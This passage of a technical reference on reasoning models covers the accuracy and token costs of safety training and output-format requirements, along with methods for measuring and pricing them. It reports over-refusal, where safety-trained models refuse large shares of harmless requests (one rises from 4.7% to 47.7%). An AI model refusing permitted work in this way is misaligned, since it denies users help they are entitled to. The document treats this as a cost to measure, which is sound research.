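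### Rewards for safety and for right answers

Most of these studies train a model to imitate example responses. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SAVeR²*, use reinforcement learning instead, and train on safety and ordinary reasoning tasks together. On harmful requests, the model earns four rewards:

- for considering in its trace whether the request is safe
- for keeping harmful content out of both trace and answer
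- for reaching the same verdict in both
- for offering something useful along with the refusal

The paper calls these rewards verifiable, but the term applies only loosely because GPT-4o does the grading. Rewards for mathematics and programming are easier to check, because a program can compare the final answer or run the code.

Training on both kinds of task can pull the parameters in opposite directions. Let *s* be the gradient for safety and *r* the gradient for reasoning, where a gradient gives the direction and size of the change that one set of rewards calls for. If the two conflict, meaning that *s* · *r* is negative, the method removes the part of *s* that opposes *r*:

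*s*′ = *s* − (*s* · *r* / ‖*r*‖²) *r*

Suppose a model has only two parameters. Training for reasoning would change them by (1, 0), and training for safety would change them by (−0.5, 1). The corrected safety change is (0, 1), which keeps the change to the second parameter and leaves the first alone. Sun and colleagues prove that, to a first approximation, this kind of change can't reduce performance on the reasoning objective. The guarantee weakens as the changes get larger, and it doesn't cover abilities that the reasoning tasks don't exercise.

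After Sun and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model for safety, its average score on five tests of general ability fell from 65.5% to 64.8%, while its average safety score rose from 44.0% to 92.8%. The drop was larger on LiveCodeBench, where the model lost 6 points. The versions with 1.5 and 14 billion parameters became slightly more accurate. The full DeepSeek-R1, with 671 billion parameters, lost 1.3 points on MMLU after the training.

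The mathematical correction explains little of this result, which seems to depend more on using a mild form of training. Without the correction, the same model scored 2.5 points lower on MATH-500 and 1.2 points lower on LiveCodeBench. Standard reinforcement learning with a single safety reward lowered average ability by less than 4 points.

### Whether the tax is inherent

The large losses seem to come mostly from how the safety training is done. They appear when the training examples contain no reasoning, when every example is a refusal, or when the learning rate is high. DirectRefusal in *Safety Tax* combined all three. Training methods that avoid these problems make models much safer and lower their scores by between zero and about 3 points, which is close to the smallest change these tests can detect.

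The best evidence that making a model safer need not reduce its reasoning ability comes from a side experiment by Xie and colleagues. They froze the original parameters of s1.1-7B and trained a small set of added ones on the rewritten DirectRefusal examples, at a fifth of the usual learning rate. Safe responses rose from 38.3% to 98.7%, and accuracy rose from 57.8% to 59.2%.

The matching run with the original text also kept its accuracy, but its safety scores on three sets of harmful requests were identical to those of the untrained model, so the training may have had no effect.

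Safety training could still inherently reduce capability slightly. Few of these studies repeat the training from the start, so a true loss of 1 point would be hard to distinguish from chance. Nearly all the models have 32 billion parameters or fewer, and outsiders can't run the experiment on a leading closed model because they have no access to it before its safety training.

### Teaching a model to recall its policies

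Safety reasoning also uses compute each time the model answers. The simplest way to make a model follow a safety policy is to put the policy in every prompt, but a full set of policies is long, and the model must process all of it each time. Deliberative alignment, which OpenAI proposed in 2024, instead trains the model to recall the policies and apply them in its trace.

Pathmanathan and Huang (2026), in *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains*, describe the procedure:

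1. Developers collect harmful and harmless requests and label each with a category, such as privacy or self-harm.
2. They give each request, together with the policy for its category, to a strong reasoning model, which writes a trace that applies the policy and then a response.
3. They delete the policy from the example and discard examples that score poorly.
4. They train the target model on what remains. It sees a request with no policy, followed by a trace that applies the policy, so it has to learn the policy itself.
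5. They often finish with reinforcement learning.

STAR-1 applies the same idea on a small scale. Wang and colleagues wrote policies for eight categories of harm and had DeepSeek-R1 apply them to about 41,000 requests. GPT-4o then graded each result for safety, use of the right policy and sound reasoning. Of these results, 2,368 got full marks on all three, and the researchers kept 1,000.

The method can itself reduce a model's performance. When Pathmanathan and Huang taught ordinary models to reason this way, weak teachers caused large losses. A 14-billion-parameter Qwen model lost 48% to 57% of its score on tests of mathematics and general knowledge after learning from the reasoning traces of a 1.5-billion-parameter model. Because the student was copying a much less capable model, this result is better evidence about the choice of teacher than about safety.

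The students also kept some of the unsafe habits they had before training. Many that had answered a harmful request once refused it in more than half of eight attempts. Pathmanathan and Huang therefore generate eight responses and pick the one whose internal state least resembles that of the original model. This reduced successful attacks by 28% to 35% on three tests, but it also lowered scores by 7.6% on grade-school mathematics and 11.4% on general knowledge. It also requires eight times as many output tokens, far more than any safety reasoning would add to a single trace.

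### What thinking does to refusals

If a model recalls its policies while thinking, thinking should improve its decisions about what to refuse. *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* tests this on Qwen3-8B, Olmo 3 7B, Phi-4-reasoning and gpt-oss-20b, using 2,500 harmful requests and several thousand harmless ones that a cautious model might refuse.

The researchers first tested whether they could predict an eventual refusal before the model had done any thinking. They trained a simple detector on each model's internal state at the first token of the trace. The detectors' AUROC ranged from 0.84 to 0.95. AUROC is the chance that a detector gives a higher refusal score to a randomly chosen request that the model refused than to a randomly chosen one that it answered. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector gives 1. A detector given only the first word of the trace did little better than guessing,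 so the information was in the model's internal state rather than the text.

This shows that the outcome is predictable, but not that the model has already decided. Many requests are so plainly harmful or harmless that anyone could predict the result from the request alone. The study makes a similar point and doesn't treat the early signal as a fault.

Next, the researchers cut traces short at five points and sampled eight responses from each. They measured disagreement as 4*q*(1 − *q*), where *q* is the share of responses that refuse. This value is 0 when all eight agree and 1 when they split evenly. With the first 20% of the trace, the average was already below 0.2 in every model, and 0.2 is about the value for a 95% to 5% split. They conclude that the outcome rarely changes after the first fifth of the thinking.

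The measure doesn't quite support that conclusion, because it only compares responses from the same point in the trace. If all eight responses were refusals after 20% of the trace and all eight were compliant at the end, the disagreement would be 0 at both points, even though the outcome had reversed.

The study's finding about wavering, mentioned in the section on traces, supports the conclusion more directly. Only 15% to 34% of traces switched between leaning towards refusal and leaning towards help, and 71% to 92% of those switches had no measurable effect on the response. When a switch did have an effect, it almost always pushed the response in the direction the text suggested, so real deliberation does occur in these traces, but rarely.

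The most practical test compared each model with thinking on and off, using 32 responses per request in each condition. The majority outcome stayed the same for 70% to 97% of requests, depending on the model and the type of request. With thinking on, no model got better at both answering harmless requests and refusing harmful ones. Qwen3-8B, Olmo 3 and Phi-4-reasoning tended to answer more of both kinds, while gpt-oss-20b refused more of both.

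Thinking can affect safety, changing the outcome for up to 30% of requests. But in these models it mostly changes how willing they are to answer in general, without helping them tell harmful requests from harmless ones. The largest of the four models has about 20 billion parameters, and the researchers chose harmful requests that were difficult to refuse, so stronger models may use their thinking better.

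### Short and long safety reasoning

Jiang and colleagues tested the effect of thinking length more directly by controlling the trace while the model responded. They ran DeepSeek models with an empty trace, with one sentence dismissing the need to think, and with a trace they forced to continue until it had been extended ten times or reached 10,000 tokens. The table shows the share of 310 harmful requests that got a safe response.

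| Trace | 7 billion parameters | 70 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 36.4% | 55.3% |
| Empty | 99.7% | 99.7% |
| One sentence | 94.2% | 99.7% |
| Extended | 42.2% | 86.9% |

Both models were least safe with the ordinary trace. Thinking less made them safer, and so did thinking for much longer.

Part of the benefit of an empty trace comes from the scoring. Jiang and colleagues counted a response as unsafe if either the trace or the answer was unsafe, and an empty trace can't contain anything unsafe. Across the DeepSeek models, 22.4% of responses to these requests paired an unsafe trace with a safe answer. Even allowing for this, the answers themselves became much safer. But the test used only harmful requests, so a model that refused everything would have received a perfect score.

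Training results also suggest that safety reasoning can be brief. In experiments by Zhang and colleagues, training on short traces or checklists protected models about as well as training on long traces from DeepSeek-R1. The long traces included extra text about possible reasons for the request, such as curiosity, which rarely changed the conclusion.

Training on long traces can even make a model less safe. Some traces rejected the dangerous part of a request but wavered over an innocent-looking part, such as a role the user wanted the model to play. After removing traces with other risky patterns, Zhang and colleagues removed these too, and the rate of harmful answers in one test fell from 45% to 21%.

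A brief check adds proportionally little to the reasoning on a hard problem. The sample checklist in Zhang's paper has about 60 words, or perhaps 100 tokens. DeepSeek-R1 averaged 9,250 tokens on the competition problems in the study of labelled traces, so the check would add about 1%. On a simple question that needs 300 tokens, it would add a third. Wavering uses more tokens than checking, and a tight token cap is a good reason to keep the check short.

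### Where safety reasoning helps

Zhang's results also contain the strongest evidence that safety reasoning is useful. Models trained on short traces answered 6.8% of the harmful requests, compared with 31.5% for models trained on empty traces. Short traces protected three of the four models much better than empty ones did. The exception was Qwen3-14B, which answered only 1.3% with empty traces but also lost much of its programming ability.

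Sun and colleagues found a smaller effect in the same direction. When they removed the reward for considering safety in the trace, their 7-billion-parameter model's share of safe responses fell from 99.6% to 93.7% on one test and from 98.4% to 89.6% on another.

These results may be compatible with the finding that thinking rarely improves refusals, because they come from varying what a model learns from during training, while that finding comes from varying how much a model thinks when it responds. A model could learn why a request is harmful from traces in its training data, yet gain little from writing a trace when it responds. Training a model on safety traces and then turning its thinking off would test this. If it stayed just as safe, developers could keep the traces in the training data and save the thinking tokens on every query.

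### Refusing harmless requests

Safety training can also make a model refuse requests that merely resemble dangerous ones, which researchers call over-refusal. Ordinary mathematics tests hardly measure this because few of their problems resemble dangerous requests.

Over-refusal has proved harder to avoid than the loss of reasoning. *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* compares nine published safety methods on its four models, and none of the 36 combinations reduced both harmful answers and over-refusals. ThinkSafe, one of the best methods, cut Qwen3-8B's harmful answers from 86.9% to 30.9% but raised its over-refusals from 6.0% to 44.6%. Training gpt-oss-20b on STAR-1 did the opposite, lowering over-refusals from 44.9% to 14.8% but raising harmful answers from 26.5% to 71.7%. The new training seems to have undone some of OpenAI's safety training.

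The results for *SAVeR²* also look less impressive when over-refusal is counted. The original 7-billion-parameter model refused 4.7% of harmless requests. After safety training it refused 47.7%, and a version also trained on harmless requests refused 22.3%. The ability and safety scores that Sun and colleagues emphasize appear to come from the version with the 47.7% refusal rate, because the safety scores match exactly.

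Including harmless requests in the training data clearly reduces over-refusal. Zhang and colleagues found that over-refusal in one model was at most 12% with 100 harmless requests in the training set, but rose as high as 54.7% without them. The 12% figure may be too low, because the harmless requests in the test came from the same collection as those in training.

Reasoning helps here too if the model has learned that it can judge a request either harmful or harmless. Each reasoning trace in R1-ACT includes a judgment of whether the request is harmful, and the full dataset includes harmless requests. Xie and colleagues found that s1.1-7B still answered 81.2% of harmless but suspicious-sounding requests after training on the full dataset, compared with about 50% after training with DirectRefusal or STAR-1. When they trained the model on just ten R1-ACT examples, all with harmful requests,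 it answered only 43.8%.

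## How to measure compliance overhead and decide what to pay

Many experiments on requirements lack a comparison needed to interpret their results. Lee and colleagues ran the freeform condition only once, Fan didn't rerun the detailed prose prompt with a higher cap, and Huang and colleagues didn't report how long the mathematics traces were after safety training. A developer testing a requirement can plan these comparisons from the start.

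### Running the test

1. Collect questions from the real workload whose answers someone can check. A freeform accuracy between about 50% and 90% leaves room for change in both directions. Don't drop individual questions because of one result, which causes the selection problem that inflated the losses in SustainScore.
2. Write one freeform prompt and one prompt with the requirement, with no other differences.
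3. Run both prompts on every question, alternating between them on the same day. Otherwise a change in how the provider serves the model, like the one Fan suspects for Claude Sonnet 4.6, could look like an effect of the requirement.
4. Score correctness and compliance separately, using a method that recognises a right answer even when its format is broken.
5. For each response, record whether it is right, whether it complies, whether it does both, its trace tokens, its answer tokens and whether it hit the cap.
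6. Count the answers that flip in each direction and apply McNemar's test.

Most of these studies use too few questions to detect small losses in accuracy. Suppose a requirement turns 10% of answers from right to wrong and 5% from wrong to right, for a net loss of 5 points. A test needs about 470 questions for an 80% chance of detecting that loss. If 15% of answers still flip but the net loss is only 2 points, it needs about 2,900. Fan's main tests used 100 questions and Lee's used at most 500 per task, so neither could reliably detect a 2-point loss on a single task.

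#### Why the joint count matters

A user who needs JSON needs answers that are both correct and valid, but separate rates for correctness and validity give only a range for how many are both. When Lee and colleagues requested JSON without enforcing it, 65.0% of outputs were valid and 56.4% were correct, so between 21.4% and 56.4% were both. With constrained decoding, 96.2% were valid and 54.3% were correct, so at least 50.5% were both. Constrained decoding lowered accuracy by about 2 percentage points, but it may have more than doubled the number of usable answers.

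The same responses often fail in both ways, so multiplying the two rates is unreliable. In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) asked models to write short Python programs and follow instructions on matters such as naming and line length. For every model, programs that passed a basic set of tests but failed a fuller one also had worse style than correct programs.

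#### Counting hidden tokens

When the trace is hidden, the billed output token count is the most dependable figure. Nous Research's *Measuring Thinking Efficiency in Reasoning Models*, which used models from 2025, found many providers' separate trace counts unreliable. For example, the count for Claude models was the length of the summary, and for some other models it exceeded the token count of the whole response.

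The length of the visible answer gives a rough check on the trace's token count. Open-weight models, whose full output is visible, produced 3 to 3.4 characters per token in those tests. At 3.2 characters per token, a 960-character answer takes about 300 tokens. If the bill is for 2,000 tokens, the trace must have used about 1,700.

### Four controls

| Control | What to run | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
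| Repeat of the baseline | The freeform prompt a second time | No particular route. It shows how many answers flip by chance |
| Rewording of equal length | The question reworded to be as long as the prompt with the requirement, as in SustainScore | Whether longer or unfamiliar wording is enough to disturb the reasoning |
| Equally detailed prose | A request for the same content without the required form | Whether the extra content, rather than its form, takes tokens or displaces working |
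| Raised cap | Every condition again with at least twice the cap | Whether the requirement takes tokens from a limited budget |

None of these controls tests the fourth route, in which training for a requirement changes the model. Testing it requires comparing the model before and after that training, on prompts without the requirement.

The invented results below show how to read the controls.

| Condition | Accuracy, usual cap | Accuracy, raised cap |
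|---|---|---|
| Freeform | 80% | 81% |
| Reworded question | 79% | 80% |
| Detailed prose | 75% | 79% |
| JSON | 68% | 76% |

Under the usual cap, JSON lowers accuracy by 12 points, of which 1 comes from the wording, 4 from the extra content and 7 from the JSON format. Under the raised cap, it lowers accuracy by 5 points, of which 1 comes from the wording, 1 from the extra content and 3 from the format. The tighter cap therefore explains about 7 of the original 12 points. If a second freeform run scored 79%, the 1-point loss from wording could not be distinguished from variation between runs.

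The remaining 3 points for the JSON form could come from shortened or disrupted working. If the recorded lengths show much less working in the JSON responses than in the prose ones, shortening is the more likely cause. But a model that has learned to stop at a certain length won't use a higher cap, so it is worth repeating the test at a higher effort setting as well.

### Splitting efficiency into three factors

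Kaiser, Frigessi and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, developed a way to compare models that works even when their traces are hidden:

Right answers per 1,000 tokens = 1,000 × *F* × *R* / *T*

*F* is the share of responses that finish within the budget, *R* is the share of finished responses that are right, and *T* is the average number of tokens per response, including unfinished ones.

The researchers applied this to 25 models on CogniLoad, a set of puzzles that require tracking several people's changing attributes through up to 250 statements. Each question and response had to fit within 32,768 tokens. Two of the models had almost the same accuracy for very different reasons.

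| | o4-mini | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Finished within the budget | 98% | 77% |
| Right when finished | 78% | 97% |
| Right overall | 76% | 75% |
| Average tokens | 6,232 | 14,416 |
| Right answers per 1,000 tokens | 0.123 | 0.052 |

Compared with o4-mini, Gemini finished 0.79 times as often, was right 1.24 times as often when it finished, and produced 0.43 times as many responses per token. The product of these three ratios, 0.42, is Gemini's efficiency relative to o4-mini's.

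The split suggests that Gemini might gain from a higher cap or from software that detects loops, while o4-mini needs better reasoning. Kaiser and colleagues present such remedies as ideas to test. The 97% is too optimistic as a forecast for a larger budget, because the puzzles Gemini didn't finish were probably harder.

The same split helps explain Fan's result for Claude Haiku 4.5. Under the heavy JSON format and the lowest cap, only 51% of the responses finished, but about 95% of those were right, compared with 88.7% under the plain prompt. Nearly all of the lost accuracy came from the lower *F*. The formula is only approximate here, because it assumes that every unfinished response is wrong, and four of Haiku's were scored as right.

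When answers must also meet a requirement, the efficiency calculation needs a fourth factor, the share of right answers that comply. Multiplying right answers per 1,000 tokens by this share gives acceptable answers per 1,000 tokens. Efficiency alone shouldn't decide the choice. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite solved only 38% of the CogniLoad puzzles, but it was almost as efficient as o4-mini, with 0.114 right answers per 1,000 tokens.

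### Tokens needed to regain the baseline

It would also help to know how much extra compute would undo the harm. The *recovery cost*, a measure defined for this reference and not taken from the studies, is the number of extra tokens per response that a model needs to regain its freeform accuracy while meeting the requirement:

Recovery cost = *T*₁ − *T*₀

*T*₀ is the average number of tokens in the freeform condition. *T*₁ is the lowest average at which the model reaches the same accuracy under the requirement. A developer finds *T*₁ by raising the cap or the effort setting in steps. The measure counts the tokens used because developers don't pay for the unused part of a cap.

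The extra length needed to recover lost accuracy depends on how much accuracy the model gains from longer responses. Suppose a requirement lowers accuracy by 4 points without changing the length of the response, and each doubling of length adds *b* points. Recovering the 4 points then multiplies the length by 2^(4/*b*). If *b* is 10, the response grows by 32%. If *b* is 2, as it might be for a model near its ceiling, the response becomes four times as long.

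Sometimes accuracy does not recover at any token cap tested. In Fan's experiment, quadrupling the cap restored only about 2 of the 28 points that GPT-4o-mini had lost, so the result to report would be "not recovered at 8,192 tokens". In this case, a developer should change the format or the procedure instead of raising the cap further. If accuracy seems to recover, the developer should check it on new questions, because trying many settings makes it likely that one will reach the baseline by luck.

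### Cost per acceptable answer

Erol, El and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-of-Pass*, divide the average cost of an attempt by its chance of success. If an attempt succeeds 80% of the time, it takes 1/0.8 = 1.25 attempts on average to get one success. The same calculation works for a requirement if success means an answer that is both right and compliant:

Cost per acceptable answer = tokens per attempt / share of acceptable answers

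Consider an invented choice between writing JSON in one pass and formatting the answer in a second pass.

| | Tokens per attempt | Right and compliant | Tokens per acceptable answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| One pass | 2,000 | 80% | 2,500 |
| Two passes | 2,300 | 90% | about 2,556 |

One pass is about 2% cheaper, assuming that the developer detects every failure at no cost and retries until an attempt succeeds, and that each retry is as likely to succeed as the first attempt.

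#### When retries fail on the same questions

Retries on the same question tend to fail together. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) gives the example of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which solves a competition mathematics problem 27% of the time on average. If every problem were equally hard, ten attempts would have a 96% chance of including at least one right answer. The chance calculated from its measured success rate on each problem is only 61%, because the model almost never solves 44 of the 128 problems.

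This can reverse the invented comparison. Suppose any question that fails once always fails, and the developer allows one retry. One pass then uses an average of 2,400 tokens per question and still succeeds on 80%, or 3,000 tokens per acceptable answer. Two passes use 2,530 tokens and succeed on 90%, or about 2,811 per acceptable answer.

Erol and colleagues estimate the success rate separately for each problem, which shows these differences. A problem the model never solves has an infinite cost, so they compare the model's cost with a human expert's and use the lower one.

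#### When failures go undetected

A program can check whether JSON is valid, but it usually can't check whether the answer inside is right. The results below for the invented example assume that the checker catches a given share of failures and never rejects an acceptable answer, that the developer retries until the checker accepts an answer, and that retries are independent.

| Failures caught | One pass: tokens, bad answers delivered | Two passes: tokens, bad answers delivered | Two passes are better if a bad answer costs more than |
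|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2,000, 20% | 2,300, 10% | 3,000 tokens |
| Half | 2,222, 11.1% | 2,421, 5.3% | 3,400 tokens |
| 90% | 2,439, 2.4% | 2,527, 1.1% | 6,600 tokens |
| All | 2,500, 0% | 2,556, 0% | Never better |

At an assumed price of $10 per million tokens, 6,600 tokens cost less than 7 cents. Two passes are therefore better for most work where someone will act on the answer, unless the checker catches almost every error.

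*Economic Evaluation of LLMs* (Zellinger and Thomson, 2025) includes this cost when comparing models. It adds up the prices of tokens, the user's waiting time, and each error or refusal to answer. On hard mathematics problems, reasoning models were the better value once an error cost more than one cent, if waiting cost nothing. When waiting cost $10 a minute, that threshold rose to about $10. Delay also matters for two-pass generation, since the user has to wait for the second call.

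They usually advise using the most powerful model available, whereas Erol and colleagues conclude that common ways to improve accuracy, such as taking a majority vote among several answers, rarely justify their cost. Much of this disagreement comes from how they treat errors. In *Cost-of-Pass*, a wrong answer adds only the price of the tokens for another attempt.

Putting a price on an error is hard. Zellinger and Thomson calculate a price of $333 for an error in medical diagnosis. Their figures imply that about one diagnostic error in 1,500 leads to a malpractice payout, which they put at $500,000. But this price counts only payouts, so it leaves out the harm to patients who never sue.

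#### The limits of checking and retrying

More retries can't fix a weak checker. Suppose it accepts every good answer and 10% of bad ones. On questions that the model gets right 80% of the time, 97.6% of the accepted answers are good. On questions that it gets right 10% of the time, only 53% are, however many retries the developer pays for:

0.1 / (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1) ≈ 53%

Adding more checkers may not help much either. Iyengar reports that a third of the wrong answers to MATH-500 problems fooled at least six of eight language-model judges.

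Stroebl and colleagues scored retries by giving a correct program 1 point and subtracting up to 8 points for a wrong program that passed the tests. Even with no penalty for computation, the best number of attempts was often five or fewer. For weak models, it was sometimes zero when the penalty for a wrong program exceeded the reward for a correct one.

A retry can also replace a right answer with a wrong one. Hegde (2026), in *Detection Is Not Enough*, derives a simple rule for this. If a retry repairs a wrong answer with probability *R* and damages a right one with probability *D*, replacing the flagged answers raises accuracy only if the share of them that are wrong exceeds:

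*D* / (*R* + *D*)

If *R* is 30% and *D* is 10%, at least a quarter of the flagged answers must be wrong. Hegde tested the idea with grade-school problems on LLaMA-2-7B-chat, an old and weak model. Retries repaired only 12.3% of its wrong answers. Even a perfect detector would have raised accuracy by only about 5 points with the same number of retries. A current model would probably repair more of its mistakes, so the rule is more useful than these numbers.

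The rule also shows why it is safer for a developer to keep the answer and repair the format of a badly formatted response than to have the model solve the problem again. The answer may already be right, and a second attempt could get it wrong.

### Choosing among the remedies

| Remedy | Added cost | What it can fix | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drop the requirement | None | Any loss caused by the prompt | The user needed the format |
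| Enforce it in code | Little or none | Invalid format | A wrong answer in a valid format |
| Format afterwards | A second call | Shortened or disturbed working | The second call changes the answer |
| Raise the effort setting | A longer trace | Too little working, missed rules | A large bill for a small gain |
| Retrain the model | A large one-off cost | Repeated failures on a stable requirement | Damage to other abilities |

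Dropping part of a requirement, starting with fields that nobody reads, may be enough. In Fan's tests on hard mathematics, GPT-4o-mini scored 34% with the heavy JSON format and used about 852 tokens per response. With the provider's JSON mode, which required valid JSON but no particular fields, it scored 51% and used about 436 tokens. The heavy format therefore took roughly 2,500 tokens per correct answer, compared with 850 for the light one.

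**Code** can meet mechanical requirements without using any model tokens. For example, it can add a fixed closing sentence or put a finished answer into a JSON field. Constrained decoding is more useful when the model has to produce the structure itself, but it doesn't always succeed. Even with enforcement, only 81.4% of LaTeX outputs in Lee's experiments were valid, presumably because some hit the cap before they were complete.

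**Formatting afterwards** suits hard questions and complicated formats, and it recovered most of the lost accuracy in Lee's experiments. Fan had the model solve the problem in one turn and submit the answer through a tool in the next. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 86%, compared with 87% in plain text, and GPT-4o-mini scored 59%, compared with 60%.

The invented example assumed that the second pass adds only 15% to the tokens. This is plausible when a long trace comes before a short answer and the second call doesn't think. Lee and colleagues warn that two passes roughly double token use when the model has to write out the whole response again. If two passes used 4,000 tokens and succeeded 90% of the time, each acceptable answer would take about 4,444 tokens on average. Two passes would then be worthwhile only if an undetected failure cost more than 20 cents, the assumed price of 20,000 tokens,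 even if the developer caught no failures.

Higher effort makes most sense when the model misses rules that it could have checked, but retrying at low effort may use fewer tokens. In the COMPLEXIF results for gpt-oss-120b, dividing the average output by the pass rate gives about 6,000 tokens per compliant response at low effort, 7,400 at medium and 17,700 at high. A program can detect these failures, so low effort with retries looks most efficient. However, the model may fail the same tasks every time, in which case higher effort may be the only way to pass them.

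**Retraining** saves money only at high volume. At the assumed token price, a $5,000 retraining run that saves 300 tokens per query breaks even after about 1.7 million queries. Retraining also requires repeating the freeform and safety tests on the new model. The safety studies suggest keeping reasoning in the training examples and using a low learning rate.

A small test on the developer's own questions is a better guide than any fixed ranking of these remedies. Iyengar studied a related choice, how to divide a budget among models, attempts and checks. A method that used a small labelled sample came within 0.8 points of the best choice in every setting, while each fixed rule fell at least 2.5 points short in at least one. The sample only has to rank the options correctly, so an error that affects all of them equally does no harm.

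### Safety as a minimum or as a price

A developer can put a price on unsafe answers, as with other errors, or set a limit on them that holds regardless of savings. Zellinger and Thomson's framework supports the first approach because their formula can include any event that has a price. They name privacy as one possible addition. Applied to safety, the formula would weigh harmful answers against wrong answers, delays and refusals of harmless requests. Over-refusal would then count against a model, whereas a limit on harmful answers alone is easiest to meet by refusing everything.

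The case for a fixed minimum is that the people harmed by an unsafe answer are often not the ones who benefit from a cheaper or more accurate model. The malpractice estimate also shows how easily a price can fail to account for the people harmed. The developer first rejects every option that falls below the minimum, then compares the rest on accuracy and cost.

Setting prices and setting limits are closely related. Zellinger and Thomson assume mathematical conditions under which every set of prices leads to the same choice as some set of limits, and vice versa. From this they prove that varying the prices can reach every efficient option, meaning every option that can't be improved in one respect without getting worse in another. Under these conditions, someone who sets a limit also implicitly sets a price.

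The equivalence can fail when there are only a few options. Suppose, in another invented case, that option A uses 1,000 tokens per query and gives unsafe answers to 4% of harmful requests. Option B uses 2,000 tokens and gives unsafe answers to 2.5%, and option C uses 2,200 and gives them to 0.5%. With a limit of 3%, B is the permitted option that uses the fewest tokens. But B is never the best choice if the developer instead values each percentage point of unsafe answers avoided at a fixed number of tokens. If that value is less than about 343 tokens per query, A is best, and above that C is best. A developer who uses a fixed limit should therefore also check how much slightly more tokens would reduce unsafe answers.

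Some training methods have a built-in priority. The correction in *SAVeR²*, for example, protects reasoning first and adjusts safety to accommodate it. A developer who wanted a fixed safety minimum would need to reverse that priority or reject any trained model that fell below the minimum.

Checking a strict minimum also takes a lot of testing. If a model gives no unsafe answers to *n* randomly chosen harmful requests, we can say with 95% confidence that the true rate is below about 3/*n*. To show that the rate is below 1 in 1,000, the model must handle about 3,000 requests without a failure. The 310 requests that Jiang and colleagues used to compare short and long traces could at best show that the rate was below about 1%.
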